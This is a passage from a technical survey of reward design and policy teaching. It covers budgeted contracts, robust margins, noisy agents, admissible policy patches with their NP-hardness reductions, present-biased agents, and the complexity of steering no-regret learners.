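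*Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* (Feldman, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2026) shows that hidden effort also complicates budgeting. If a requester can see how hard people work, she can pay each chosen worker their cost, and the problem is Knapsack. If she can see only the results, she has to reserve money for bonuses that she may never pay. Suppose effort costs each of two workers 1 and succeeds half the time, and success is impossible without effort. A requester with a budget of 2 who can see effort pays both workers 1 and expects one success. If she cannot see it, she has to promise the first worker 2 for a success and can approach the second only if the first fails, so she expects only 0.75 successes.

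In this setting, Feldman and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms that guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum when the number of workers, effort levels or possible outcomes is fixed. If all three can grow, no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

The guarantees for STAR and DFAR also depend on the extra budget. If the designer can spend no more than 8, STAR with $\alpha = 0.05$ guarantees her only the best value for a budget of about 7.6. In the knapsack example that value is 8, while the best value for the full budget is 12. Ben-Porat and colleagues show that if the agent will give up a small amount $\delta$ in her favor, STAR reaches the optimum with the original budget, in time that grows with the cube of $1/\delta$.

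### Nearly equal bonuses, very different behaviour

The agent's response to a bonus can change abruptly. In the knapsack example, bonuses of 4 on items 2 and 3 bring the designer 12, while bonuses of 3.99 bring her nothing because the agent then leaves both items. Ben-Porat and colleagues say this is why standard bilevel methods don't help. Between the jumps, small changes in the bonuses don't change the agent's behaviour, so the designer can't learn from them whether to raise or lower the bonuses.

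A designer who cannot rely on the agent to break ties in her favor has to offer slightly more than 4 for each item, which exceeds her budget of 8. She can then guarantee at most 8, by offering a little over 5 for item 1. Ben-Porat and colleagues show that if the process can never revisit a state, a small increase in the budget is enough to break every tie. The designer adds a tiny bonus to each action she wants and doubles it with each step back from the end, so that an agent that deviates always loses more than it could gain from all the later tiny bonuses.

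Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, study reward design under a fixed budget. In one of their examples, an attacker moves through a grid with two targets, worth 3 and 2. The defender can place a decoy worth up to 1 on the way to the lesser target, and gets 1 if the attacker visits it. With a decoy worth 1, both routes are worth 3 to the attacker. The defender therefore gets 1 in the optimistic version, where the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor, and 0 in the pessimistic version, where the attacker breaks them against the defender. A decoy worth less than 1 doesn't attract the attacker in either version.

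They divide the possible reward schemes into regions according to the agent's best response. A scheme's margin is the total error in the rewards that it can tolerate before that response stops being best, so it is positive inside a region and zero on the boundary. They prove that if the designer can reach the optimistic optimum without spending her whole budget, some optimal scheme has a positive margin, and a mixed-integer program can find it. Such a scheme gives her the optimal value however the agent breaks ties, and even if the agent slightly misperceives the added rewards.

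The agent may still have several best responses, but they are all equally good for the designer. If one best response in the decoy problem visited decoys more often than another, making every decoy slightly less attractive would rule out the first, so the scheme would have no margin. In the knapsack example, a budget of 8.5 lets the designer offer 4.25 for each of items 2 and 3, which gives a margin of 0.25.

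### Noisy agents

A common model of agents that don't always find their best response, called quantal response, assumes that they choose worse actions less often, but not never. An agent of this kind that faces a single item with cost $c$ and bonus $b$ takes it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{(c-b)/\tau}},$$

where a larger $\tau$ means more noise. With $\tau = 0.1$ and $c = 4$, the probability is 48 per cent for a bonus of 3.99, 50 per cent for 4 and 95 per cent for 4.3. The jump has become a smooth curve. According to Ben-Porat and colleagues, Yu and Ho used an agent with bounded rationality in 2022 to turn the designer's problem into a continuous optimization problem, which makes heuristics that follow the slope available. They point out that this approach comes with no guarantee of a nearly optimal result.

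Noise can also change which scheme is best. Suppose the designer posts a separate bonus for each of the three items, and $\tau = 0.1$. With a budget of 8, offering 4 for each of items 2 and 3 now gives her a total expected value of 6, so she does better to spend the money on item 1, which gives her almost 8. With a budget of 9, offering 4.5 for each of items 2 and 3 gives her about 11.9. If the agent were perfectly rational, she would instead use that budget to pay exactly 5 for item 1 and 4 for item 2, and get 14.

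Wu and colleagues bound the loss of a designer who assumes a rational agent but faces a noisy one. If her scheme is optimal and has a positive margin, she gets at least a fraction

$$1 - \frac{2\tau \ln|\mathcal{A}|}{b\,(1-\gamma)}$$

of the value she expects. Here $b$ is the gap, for the agent, between its best policy and the best of the policies that are not best responses. With five actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $b = 1$, the guarantee is 97 per cent for $\tau = 0.001$ and 68 per cent for $\tau = 0.01$. For $\tau = 0.05$, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing.

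### Bonuses and penalties

In a one-step problem such as the route example, a bonus on one response can replace equal fines on all the others. In an MDP the effects can differ, because bonuses make a state more attractive to the agent and fines make it less so. Suppose the agent can stay outside a room and get 1, or go in and choose between L, which is worth 2, and R, which is worth 0. The designer wants the agent to go in and choose R. If she puts a bonus of 2 on R, the room is still worth 2, so the agent goes in. If she puts a fine of 2 on L, the room is worth 0 and the agent stays outside. For the bonus to have the same effect as the fine, she would also have to charge the agent 2 for going in.

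That entry charge is a simple case of potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, according to Wu and colleagues. The designer picks any function $\Phi$ of the states and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole path, these terms cancel except for one that depends on the starting state, so the agent's best policies stay the same. A constant $\Phi$ adds the same amount to every reward, so if the agent acts forever, the designer can replace fines of up to 5 with bonuses equal to 5 minus the fine. This replacement fails if the agent can end the process early. For example, an agent that can finish a job in two or five steps takes five if the designer pays it 1 per step, but two if the designer fines it 1 per step.

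Under a budget, rewards and penalties are not equivalent even where they would produce the same behaviour. Zhang and Parkes count only what the agent collects, so a fine that the agent avoids uses none of the budget. If they allowed penalties, the designer in the knapsack example could fine the agent 5, 4 and 4 for leaving the three items. The agent would take all of them, and the designer would get 20 without spending anything. Their ban on penalties therefore makes the budget a real constraint. If the agent could refuse the whole arrangement, however, these fines would fail, because it would leave rather than bear costs of 13 for no reward.

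Ben-Porat and colleagues count every amount offered against the budget. If the same budget also had to cover fines, a bonus on one of two actions in a state would use as much of it as a fine on the other. With more actions, fines would use more, as in the route example, because the designer has to fine every action that the agent prefers to the target.

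## Penalising forbidden actions at the lowest cost

A designer often has a reward function that mostly works and only wants the agent to avoid a few actions. This aim is looser than those considered so far, where she wanted either a particular policy or the most valuable one her budget allowed. She also wants to change the rewards as little as possible, because they still describe the task. If every state has a permitted action, a large penalty on each forbidden action is enough to make the agent avoid them, but finding the smallest change that works is NP-hard, even approximately.

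### Two costs

In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022), Banihashem, Singla and colleagues divide the actions in each state into admissible and inadmissible ones. The agent can still take the inadmissible, or forbidden, actions, but the designer doesn't want it to. A policy is admissible if it takes no forbidden action in any state it can reach.

The designer replaces the original reward function $\bar R$ with a new one, $R$. The agent then follows some deterministic policy that scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible under $R$, where a policy's score $\rho$ is its expected discounted reward multiplied by $1-\gamma$. If $\mathrm{Opt}_\varepsilon(R)$ is the set of these policies, she solves

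$$\min_{R}\ \max_{\pi \in \mathrm{Opt}_\varepsilon(R)}\ \|\bar R - R\|_2 - \lambda\,\rho(\pi, \bar R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{every } \pi \in \mathrm{Opt}_\varepsilon(R) \text{ is admissible}.$$

The first term is the size of the patch, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the rewards. A penalty counts in full even if the agent never incurs it, whereas Zhang and Parkes counted only what the agent collects. The second term measures how well the agent still does the original task, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters to the designer. The maximum makes this a pessimistic version of the problem but, as in the first section, a fixed margin $\varepsilon$ ensures that an optimal solution exists if there is an admissible policy.

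### A patch in four states

This example spreads the three routes from the first section over four states. The rewards are the agent's, and the example leaves out discounting and the margin $\varepsilon$.

| State | Forbidden action | Permitted action |
|---|---|---|
| Junction 1 | Take road A to the destination (10) | Continue to junction 2 (0) |
| Junction 2 | Take road B to the destination (9) | Continue to junction 3 (0) |
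| Junction 3 | None | Take road C to the destination (6) |
| Destination | None | Stop (0) |

As before, a penalty of 2 on A only moves the agent to B. If the designer then penalises B by 2, B is worth 7 and A is worth 8, so the agent goes back to A. She can keep raising the penalty on whichever action the agent chooses until she reaches the penalties from the first section, a little over 4 on A and 3 on B. These make a patch of size a little over $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$.

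A bonus of slightly more than 4 on C would also work, giving a patch of size about 4. The smallest patch combines penalties and bonuses. It subtracts 0.75 from A and 0.5 from B, and adds 0.75 to the first "continue", 1.25 to the second and 1.25 to C. All three routes are then worth 9.25, and a tiny further change puts C ahead. The size of this patch is $\sqrt{4.5}$, or about 2.12.

None of these five numbers can be worked out separately. For example, if road B did not exist, the smallest patch would take 1 off A and add 1 to each of the three steps towards C. The right penalty at junction 1 therefore depends on a tempting option at junction 2 that the agent hasn't yet taken.

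### Why accepting any admissible policy makes the problem harder

The five numbers are easy to compute because the example has only one admissible policy. When the target policy is fixed, the best-response conditions are linear, as in the previous section, so a standard convex program can find the smallest patch. The same problem arises in reward poisoning, where an attacker tampers with rewards to force a policy on an agent. If the target policy never reaches some states, the problem is more complicated, but Banihashem and colleagues give a convex program whose patch exceeds the smallest one by at most an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$.

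Accepting any admissible policy gives the designer more ways to succeed, so her smallest patch cannot get larger, but it becomes harder to find. Suppose that in some state a forbidden action is worth 2 and two permitted actions, X and Y, are worth 0. A bonus of 2.1 on X works, and so does a bonus of 2.1 on Y. A bonus of 1.05 on each, halfway between these two patches, fails because the forbidden action is still worth more. The set of working patches is therefore not convex, and the designer must choose which permitted action to promote in each such state, which gives $2^{50}$ combinations for 50 states.

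### The covering problem behind the hardness proof

Banihashem and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a patch within a factor of

$$\sqrt{(|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|)^{1-p}}$$

of the smallest, for any constant $p$ between 0 and 1. For 10,000 pairs of states and actions, this factor approaches 100 as $p$ approaches 0. The result holds even if the designer doesn't care about performance ($\lambda = 0$).

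They reduce from exact cover by 3-sets. The input is a set of $3k$ elements and a list of triples, and the question is whether some $k$ of the triples contain every element. With six elements and the triples {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {4,5,6}, the answer is yes, because the first and third triples cover everything. The reduction builds an MDP as follows:

1. Each triple becomes a state with a reward of 0.
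2. Each element becomes a state with one forbidden action and several permitted ones, each leading to a triple that contains the element. The permitted actions fall just short of the lead they need over the forbidden one. An extra reward of 1 in the triple's state would make up the difference.
3. A control state limits how much the designer can add. Its forbidden action leads to a random triple, so it becomes more attractive with every reward she adds. Its permitted action keeps the necessary lead only while the added rewards total no more than about $k$.
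4. The MDP contains many copies of the element states and the control state, so changing the rewards there directly requires a very large patch.

If $k$ triples cover all the elements, the designer adds 1 to each of them. Every element then has a good enough permitted action, the control state stays safe, and the patch has size $\sqrt{k}$. Suppose the third triple in the example is instead {1,5,6}. Only the first triple contains 2, only the second contains 4, and only the third contains 6. Covering every element would then require raising all three, which would make the agent take the forbidden action in the control state. The designer can only avoid this by changing rewards in every copy of some state. The number of copies determines how much larger that patch is.

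The designer can always penalise the forbidden actions directly. But in this MDP they occur in many states, so a small patch has to change a few rewards that many of those states share, and choosing which rewards to change is the covering problem.

### Choosing a target and forcing it

Banihashem and colleagues replace the original problem with a surrogate in which the designer picks one admissible policy and makes the agent follow it. This costs her at most

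$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\min}} \sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|}$$

more than the optimum of the original problem. Here $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest share of discounted time that any deterministic policy spends in a state it visits. With 25 states, four actions, $\mu_{\min} = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments below, it would be 100, which is too large to be useful. The surrogate is also NP-hard to approximate, but it turns the search for rewards into a search for a policy.

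The surrogate is easy when the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next. The designer can then treat each state separately and promote the permitted action with the highest original reward. She lowers every better action to a common level and raises the promoted one to just above it, choosing the level so that the total reduction equals the increase. If the three routes were three actions in a single state, that level would be 8.33. A would lose 1.67, B would lose 0.67 and C would gain 2.33, for a patch of size 2.94. The patch in the four-state version was only 2.12 because the designer could spread the bonus for C over three steps.

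For general MDPs, Banihashem and colleagues bound the total cost, meaning the size of the patch plus $\lambda$ times the score lost relative to the best unrestricted policy. If $g$ is the gap in score between that policy and the best admissible one, the total lies between

$$\Bigl(\lambda + \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\Bigr)\, g \quad \text{and} \quad \Bigl(\lambda + \frac{1}{\mu_{\min}}\Bigr)\, g + \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\min}} \sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|}.$$

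With $\lambda = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\mu_{\min} = 0.01$, this ranges from $1.05g$ to more than $101g$. A second pair of bounds, based on the largest loss a policy incurs in any state it visits, is about as wide for these values.

The practical method is a local search. It starts from the best admissible policy and computes the patch that forces it. It then goes through the states this policy visits, starting with those where the policy's action falls furthest short of the agent's best action. In each state, it bans the policy's action, finds the best remaining policy and computes its patch. If the total improves, the algorithm keeps the ban and restarts from the new policy. It stops when no single ban helps. The result is never worse than forcing the best admissible policy, but it may be far from optimal.

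They compared the local search with two simpler methods on small navigation problems, using $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. One forces the best admissible policy, and the other forces the admissible policy with the smallest maximum loss across states. The table gives the surrogate's objective, where lower is better.

| Problem | Best admissible policy | Smallest largest loss | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
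| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Hacked actions | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

In the cliff problem, the agent must avoid the edge on its way to a goal. The local search keeps the best admissible policy, which takes a longer path. The second method makes the agent move back and forth between two states without reaching the goal.

The second problem has goals worth 50, 10 and 5, and the action that leads to the goal worth 50 is forbidden. The goal worth 10 is permitted, but the local search sends the agent to the goal worth 5 because this takes a much smaller patch. In the third problem, the agent receives reward for walking on grass that the designer wants to preserve, and the local search sends it to a different goal than it would otherwise choose. In both problems, the smaller patch leads to worse performance on the original task.

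These tests show an improvement over simple methods, but the paper does not report how close the results are to the optimum. The algorithm also needs a table of all states and actions, so it does not apply directly to problems with too many states to list.

### Penalties for several agents

The same measure of patch size also applies when a designer teaches one policy to several agents with different rewards. Suppose one agent loses 1 by taking the desired action and another is indifferent. A bonus of 1 persuades the first agent, but the second may feel cheated because it gets nothing for the same behaviour. A penalty of 1 on the alternative action would also persuade the first agent, and neither agent would incur it.

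In *Envy-free Policy Teaching to Multiple Agents*, Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) call a set of schemes envy-free if no agent would prefer another agent's scheme. They prove that large enough penalties on every departure from the target policy always achieve this, even when every agent gets the same scheme. Bonuses alone can fail even for two agents with identical rewards, if their discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5.

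The envy-free schemes with the smallest total size are the solution of a convex program, so fairness doesn't make the computation hard, but it can make the patches much larger. Let $n$ be the number of agents, $m$ the number of state-action pairs, and $L = 1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor of the most patient agent. In the worst case, fairness multiplies the total size by a factor on the order of $nL\sqrt{m}$ if the designer can use penalties, or $nL^2\sqrt{m}$ if she can use only bonuses and all agents have the same discount factor. These results assume a single target policy.

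### Prohibition instead of penalties

If the designer can remove the forbidden actions, for example by closing roads A and B, she doesn't need to compute anything, because the agent itself picks the best remaining policy. A very large penalty has the same effect, but it also makes the patch very large.

Prohibition is also more robust. The smallest patch in the four-state example leaves all three routes worth almost exactly 9.25. If the agent values A at 10.1 instead of 10, it takes A again, whereas closing the road works whatever A is worth. A larger $\varepsilon$ gives some protection against such differences but requires a larger patch.

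The comparison is different for agents that give too much weight to the present. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, model such an agent as a traveller through a network of tasks. The agent counts the cost of the next step in full but multiplies all later costs, and the reward at the end, by a factor $\beta$ below 1. It takes the first step of the plan with the lowest perceived cost, then plans again. It gives up if the perceived cost of even that plan exceeds the discounted reward. The designer wants the agent to reach the end for the smallest possible reward.

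In one of their examples, a student has three weeks to complete two projects. A week with no project costs her 1, a week with one costs 4 and a week with both costs 9. The reward for passing is 16, and $\beta = 1/2$. After an idle first week, doing one project now and one later seems to cost $4 + 4/2 = 6$, while leaving both to the last week seems to cost $1 + 9/2 = 5.5$, so she waits. In the last week the work costs 9 but she values the reward at only 8, so she drops out. She finishes the course if the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, a kind of help that an agent with $\beta = 1$ would never need.

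The agent sometimes keeps going only because of an option it plans to use but never does, so the designer can't simply choose a path and delete everything else. Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014), in *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning*, proved that finding a set of deletions that works for a given reward is NP-hard. Albers and Kraft (2016), in *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents*, gave an algorithm that comes within a factor of $1 + \sqrt{n}$ of the smallest sufficient reward in a network with $n$ states, and showed that no efficient algorithm can do much better.

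They also studied rewards placed along the way. Suppose a family promises a child 10 for washing the car, which takes 1 unit of effort, and then cleaning a very untidy room, which takes 6. With $\beta = 1/3$, the whole plan looks worthwhile at first, since $1 + (6 - 10)/3$ is negative. Once the car is clean, the room still takes 6 units of effort but the reward feels like 3.33, so the child stops and the family gets a clean car without paying. Deciding whether a designer can get what she wants without paying is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a payment within any fixed factor of the lowest unless P = NP.

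In *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Albers and Kraft (2017) let the designer raise the cost of a step instead of deleting it. The table compares the three tools. The first two rows concern the reward needed at the end, and the third concerns the total the agent collects.

| Tool | Factor an efficient algorithm guarantees | Factor that is NP-hard to achieve |
|---|---|---|
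| Deleting steps | $1 + \sqrt{n}$ | Anything below $\sqrt{n}/3$ |
| Raising costs | 2 | 1.08192 |
| Rewards along the way | None | Any |

With 900 states, the guarantee for deletion is a factor of 31, and no efficient algorithm can get below 10 unless P = NP.

Penalties can also achieve more than prohibition. Suppose an agent with $\beta = 1/2$ faces a long path of tiny steps with a total cost of about 8. Every point on the path also offers a shortcut with a free first step and a second step that costs 2. The shortcut appears to cost only 1, so the agent enters it and then needs a reward of at least 4 to take the second step. If the designer deletes enough shortcuts to keep the agent on the path, the path looks so costly that the agent again needs at least 4. If the designer instead charges a tiny fee for entering each shortcut, the agent always prefers to take one more small step and use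 the next shortcut, so a reward of slightly more than 2 is enough.

The agent never pays the fee, but it incurs a total cost of about 8 for a reward of about 2, so this scheme works by exploiting its bias. In general, using penalties instead of prohibition can reduce the required reward by at most a factor of $1/\beta$. If the minimum-cost path has cost $d$, deleting everything else works with a reward of $d/\beta$, and no penalties can work with a reward below $d$.

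Raising costs is easier to optimize than deleting actions because the designer can adjust each penalty to the size of the temptation. If she knows which path she wants the agent to take, she can work backwards from the end and, at each state, fine every other exit just enough to make it slightly worse than the one on the path. Fines at earlier states don't affect later choices, so one pass is enough, and the agent never pays any of them. Albers and Kraft show that these fines require only a slightly larger reward than the best penalties for the same path. With deletion, an exit either remains as a temptation or disappears from the agent's plans entirely, and choosing the best deletions is hard to approximate even when the path is known.

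Optimal penalties are NP-hard to find because the designer still has to choose the path. The 2-approximation algorithm chooses the path that minimizes the highest perceived cost of any single step. Penalties can only raise perceived costs, so the reward must cover at least that step. The algorithm then sets the penalties so that the lowest-cost route to the end from any state costs at most twice as much as before, and twice the minimum reward is enough.

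This guarantee doesn't carry over to admissible policy teaching, where unpaid penalties still count towards the size of the patch.

Later work adds tasks that the agent must not skip. *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (2024) introduced this version. In *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026), Belova, Dementiev and colleagues give an algorithm that is efficient when the network is close to a tree and its paths to the end have few different costs.

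## Agents that are still learning and designers that use gradients

Most of the agents discussed so far see the whole scheme and compute a best response to it. Many agents instead learn from experience, one round at a time. A designer who knows how such an agent learns can try to steer it, but finding even an approximately optimal plan is also NP-hard unless the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. Designers can also learn, using gradients to adjust the rewards in small steps while the agent trains. These methods are practical, but they guarantee only that the final design is a stationary point, where the gradient gives no direction for further improvement.

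### A game played many times

Suppose the designer and the agent play the same game for $T$ rounds. In each round she picks an action $i$, which could be one of several penalty schemes, and the agent picks a response $j$. They receive $d(i,j)$ and $r(i,j)$, as in the section on commitments. The agent doesn't know what she will do next, so it keeps a score for each response, which is the total that response would have earned if the agent had played it in every round so far:

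$$S_t(j) = \sum_{u<t} r(i_u, j).$$

An agent that uses fictitious play always picks the response with the highest score. Multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, is a softer rule that picks response $j$ with probability

$$y_t(j) = \frac{e^{\eta S_t(j)}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\eta S_t(j')}}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ determines how strongly the agent reacts to differences in score. If $\eta = 0.01$, the agent is 2.7 times as likely to choose a response that leads another by 100 points, and 22,000 times as likely if the lead is 1,000 points. As $\eta$ grows, the rule approaches fictitious play.

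Both rules are mean-based, a property that Braverman and colleagues introduced in 2018. A learning rule is $\gamma_T$-mean-based if, in every round and for every pair of responses $j$ and $j'$,

$$y_t(j) \le \gamma_T \quad \text{whenever} \quad S_t(j') > S_t(j) + \gamma_T T.$$

In words, the agent rarely picks a response that is far behind another one.

An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single response in every round. With a suitable learning rate, multiplicative weights has "no regret", meaning that its regret per round shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, but fictitious play has no such guarantee.

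The designer knows all the payoffs and the learning rule, so she can check any plan by simulating the agent. But with just ten actions and 100 rounds, there are already $10^{100}$ plans to check.

### Why the order of moves matters

In the following game, the designer's payoff comes first.

| | Agent plays L | Agent plays M | Agent plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer plays U | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
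| Designer plays D | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The designer's best fixed commitment gives her a payoff of 0. Her payoff is always 0 if the agent plays L and always −2 if it plays M. R is a best response for the agent only if she plays U at least half the time, and then her payoff from R is at most 0.

Against fictitious play, the designer can do much better by playing U for 1,000 rounds and then D for 1,000. During the first half the agent plays L, whose score rises to 100 while R's stays at 0 and M's falls to −1,000. After the switch to D, L loses a point per round and falls behind R after 100 rounds, but M needs all 1,000 rounds to catch up with R. The agent therefore plays R for about 900 rounds, and the designer earns about 1,800. If she played D first and then U, she would lose about 4,000, because the agent would play M almost throughout.

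The agent earns a total of 0, as it would have by always playing R or always playing M, so it has no regret. But M would have earned it 1 more in each of the 900 rounds when it played R. An agent with no *swap* regret could not have gained much by replacing every use of one response with another, so it avoids losses of this kind. Deng, Schneider and Sivan showed in 2019 that in some games a designer facing a mean-based agent can beat the best commitment by an amount proportional to $T$. She cannot do this against an agent with no swap regret.

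A designer can find the best commitment with linear programs and repeat it in every round. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024) note in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* that this secures the commitment's value against any no-regret agent. The hardness results below concern finding strategies that earn more than this value.

### From one lost round to a loss in every round

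Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis proved that it is NP-hard to find the best plan against fictitious play. They reduce from the same round-trip problem as Dibangoye and colleagues, the Hamiltonian cycle problem, here for a network with $n$ junctions. In each round, the designer picks a one-way road, and the agent picks either a junction or a junction's "alarm". She earns 1 if her road leaves the junction that the agent picked, and nothing if the agent picked an alarm. A road from $u$ to $v$ changes the agent's scores as follows:

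- Junction $v$ gains 1.
- Junction $u$ loses 4, or 0.1 if it is the starting junction.
- The alarm of $u$ gains 0.85.

Suppose three junctions are connected in a loop from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. The agent breaks the first tie in favour of junction 1. After the designer plays the road from 1 to 2, junction 2 leads with a score of 1, so the agent picks it next. The designer continues around the loop, and after three rounds junction 1 has a score of 0.9, just above the alarms at 0.85. The agent therefore picks junction 1 again, and the designer also earns 1 in the fourth round. If she leaves a junction twice before completing the round trip, its alarm reaches 1.7 and the agent picks the alarm. She can therefore earn 1 in each of $n+1$ rounds exactly when the network has a full round trip.

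The proof separates a total of $n+1$ from a total of $n$, so it doesn't rule out efficient plans that lose only one round's reward, a loss that would hardly matter in a long game.

Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved a much stronger result for multiplicative weights. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total within $cT$ of the best, for some constant $c > 0$. This holds even if the agent learns slowly, with $\eta$ as small as $1/T^{0.99}$. A slow agent hardly reacts to a single round, so the designer in their construction plays each road many times before moving to the next.

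The proof starts from a travelling salesman problem in which every distance is 1 or 2. Even with this restriction, finding a tour within about 0.2 per cent of the shortest is NP-hard, and the gap carries over to the game. In the first stage of the proof, where the agent starts with some scores already built up, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1069/1070 of the best total. This does not rule out an efficient algorithm that guarantees 99.9 per cent.

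### Activate a vertex, then harvest it

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the result to all mean-based agents that abandon losing responses quickly enough, and also allows the designer to randomize in every round.

Fix a number $\beta$ with $0 < \beta \le 1$ and a rational number $\zeta$ with $0 < \zeta < \beta/2$. There are a constant $c > 0$ and a family of games, constructible in polynomial time, with at most $T^\beta$ actions per side. The designer's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the agent's lie between −1 and 1, and all scores start at 0. Take any fixed, deterministic $\gamma_T$-mean-based learning rule for which $\gamma_T T$ becomes negligible compared with $T^{1-\zeta}$ as $T$ grows. Then, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm that writes out a plan, with or without randomization, can guarantee

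$$R_{\text{alg}}(T) \ \ge\ R^\star_{\text{pure}}(T) - cT + o(T)$$

on every game in the family at all sufficiently large values of $T$ that the reduction uses.

Here $R_{\text{alg}}$ is what the designer earns from the algorithm's plan, $R^\star_{\text{pure}}$ is the most the designer can earn from a plan without randomization, and $o(T)$ is an error that becomes negligible compared with $T$. "Deterministic" means the history determines the agent's probabilities. Multiplicative weights with $\eta = 1/\sqrt{T}$ qualifies if $\zeta$ is below 1/2. The algorithm may be tailored to the agent's rule.

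The reduction starts from a graph with $N$ vertices in which one wants a large independent set, as in the proof about unknown agent types. The designer has a setup action, and can also "activate" or "harvest" each vertex. The agent has a neutral response, a "paying" response for each vertex, and an alarm for each vertex and each edge. The designer earns 1 if she harvests a vertex while the agent plays that vertex's paying response, and nothing otherwise. Her actions change the agent's scores as follows:

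| Designer plays | Neutral response | Paying response of $v$ | Alarm of $v$ | Alarm of each edge at $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | 0 | $-1/N$ | $-3/(2N)$ | $-3/(2N)$ |
| Activate $v$ | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Harvest $v$ | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Setup affects every vertex and edge, while activating or harvesting $v$ leaves the scores of other vertices unchanged. Take three vertices in a row, with edges from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, and suppose the agent always picks the highest score:

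1. The designer plays setup for 300 rounds. Every paying response falls to −100 and every alarm to −150.
2. She activates vertex 1 for 150 rounds. Its paying response rises to 50, and its alarm and the alarm of the first edge rise to 0.
3. She harvests vertex 1 for 50 rounds and earns 50, while the score of its paying response falls back to 0.
4. She does the same with vertex 3 and earns another 50.

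If the designer had activated vertex 2 in step 4, its paying response would have reached 50, but the alarm of the edge between 1 and 2 would have reached 150, so the agent would have played the alarm and she would have earned nothing. In general, an independent set of size $k$ earns her about $kT/(6N)$.

The proof also requires every profitable plan to reveal a large independent set, including plans that mix many actions in every round. Let $s$, the setup level, be the number of setup rounds so far divided by $N$. A vertex can be profitable only while its response scores close to the top. Allowing for some slack, this means the designer must have activated the vertex at least $0.9s$ times and each of its neighbours at most $0.6s$ times. Suppose a vertex meets these conditions at some level $s \ge L$. Its activation count is then at least $0.9L$ and never falls, so a neighbour can meet them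 later only once $0.6s \ge 0.9L$, or $s \ge 1.5L$. The vertices that are profitable while $s$ grows from $L$ to just under $1.5L$ therefore form an independent set.

Adding up these stretches shows that a plan earns at most about $6kT/N$, where $k$ is the size of the largest independent set it reveals. The argument uses only total counts, which can be fractions, so randomizing doesn't help her. In the one-round commitment problem, by contrast, randomizing makes linear programming possible.

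Dinur and Safra proved in 2005 that, for some constant $r$, it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs with an independent set of size $N/r$ from graphs with none larger than $N/(128r)$. A designer who could efficiently get within $cT$ of the best total, where $c = 1/(24r)$, could tell the two kinds of graph apart.

### What a constant loss per round means

A designer who loses $cT$ in total over $T$ rounds loses an average of $c$ per round. Playing longer does not reduce this average, as it would if the total loss were fixed.

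The constant $c$ is small because $r$ is large, but the totals in these games are small too. In a graph with an independent set of size $N/r$, the designer's best total is at least about $T/(6r)$, and the loss can be up to a quarter of that. The same bounds rule out a guarantee of even 30 per cent of the best total, because on these graphs such a guarantee would reveal an independent set of more than $N/(128r)$ vertices. Dinur and Safra's theorem holds with any constant in place of 128, so no fixed percentage can be guaranteed.

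The games grow with $T$, however. If $T$ is a million and $\beta = 1/2$, each side may have up to 1,000 actions. The theorem doesn't establish how hard it is to steer an agent through one fixed, small game for a very long time. It also requires exact payoffs, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether random noise in the payoffs would make the problem easier. Efficient methods exist for agents with a short memory and for some structured problems, including repeated auctions and some contracts.

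### When interests are opposed

In a zero-sum game, where the designer's gain is the agent's loss, good plans are easy to find. In each round, the designer computes the agent's current probabilities and plays the best action against them. She earns at least the value of the game, which is the average payoff she can secure against any opponent. Over $T$ rounds, no plan can earn her more than $T$ times this value plus the agent's regret, so Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis conclude that this rule's total payoff is within the agent's regret of the optimum.

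She can still profit a little from the agent's delay. Suppose they play matching pennies with stakes of 1, where she wants a match and the value of the game is 0. The agent uses multiplicative weights with learning rate $\eta$. If she plays tails first, the agent becomes more likely to play heads in the next round, so she plays heads. The agent's scores for heads and tails are then equal again, and she repeats the cycle. She earns $\tanh(\eta)/2$ per round on average, or about 0.05 if $\eta = 0.1$.

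Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis show that, with payoffs between −1 and 1 and $m$ responses, the designer can beat the value of the game by at most $\ln(m)/\eta + \eta T/2$ over $T$ rounds. For two responses, a million rounds and $\eta = 0.001$, this bound is about 1,200, or 0.0012 per round.

### A designer who commits to a learning rule

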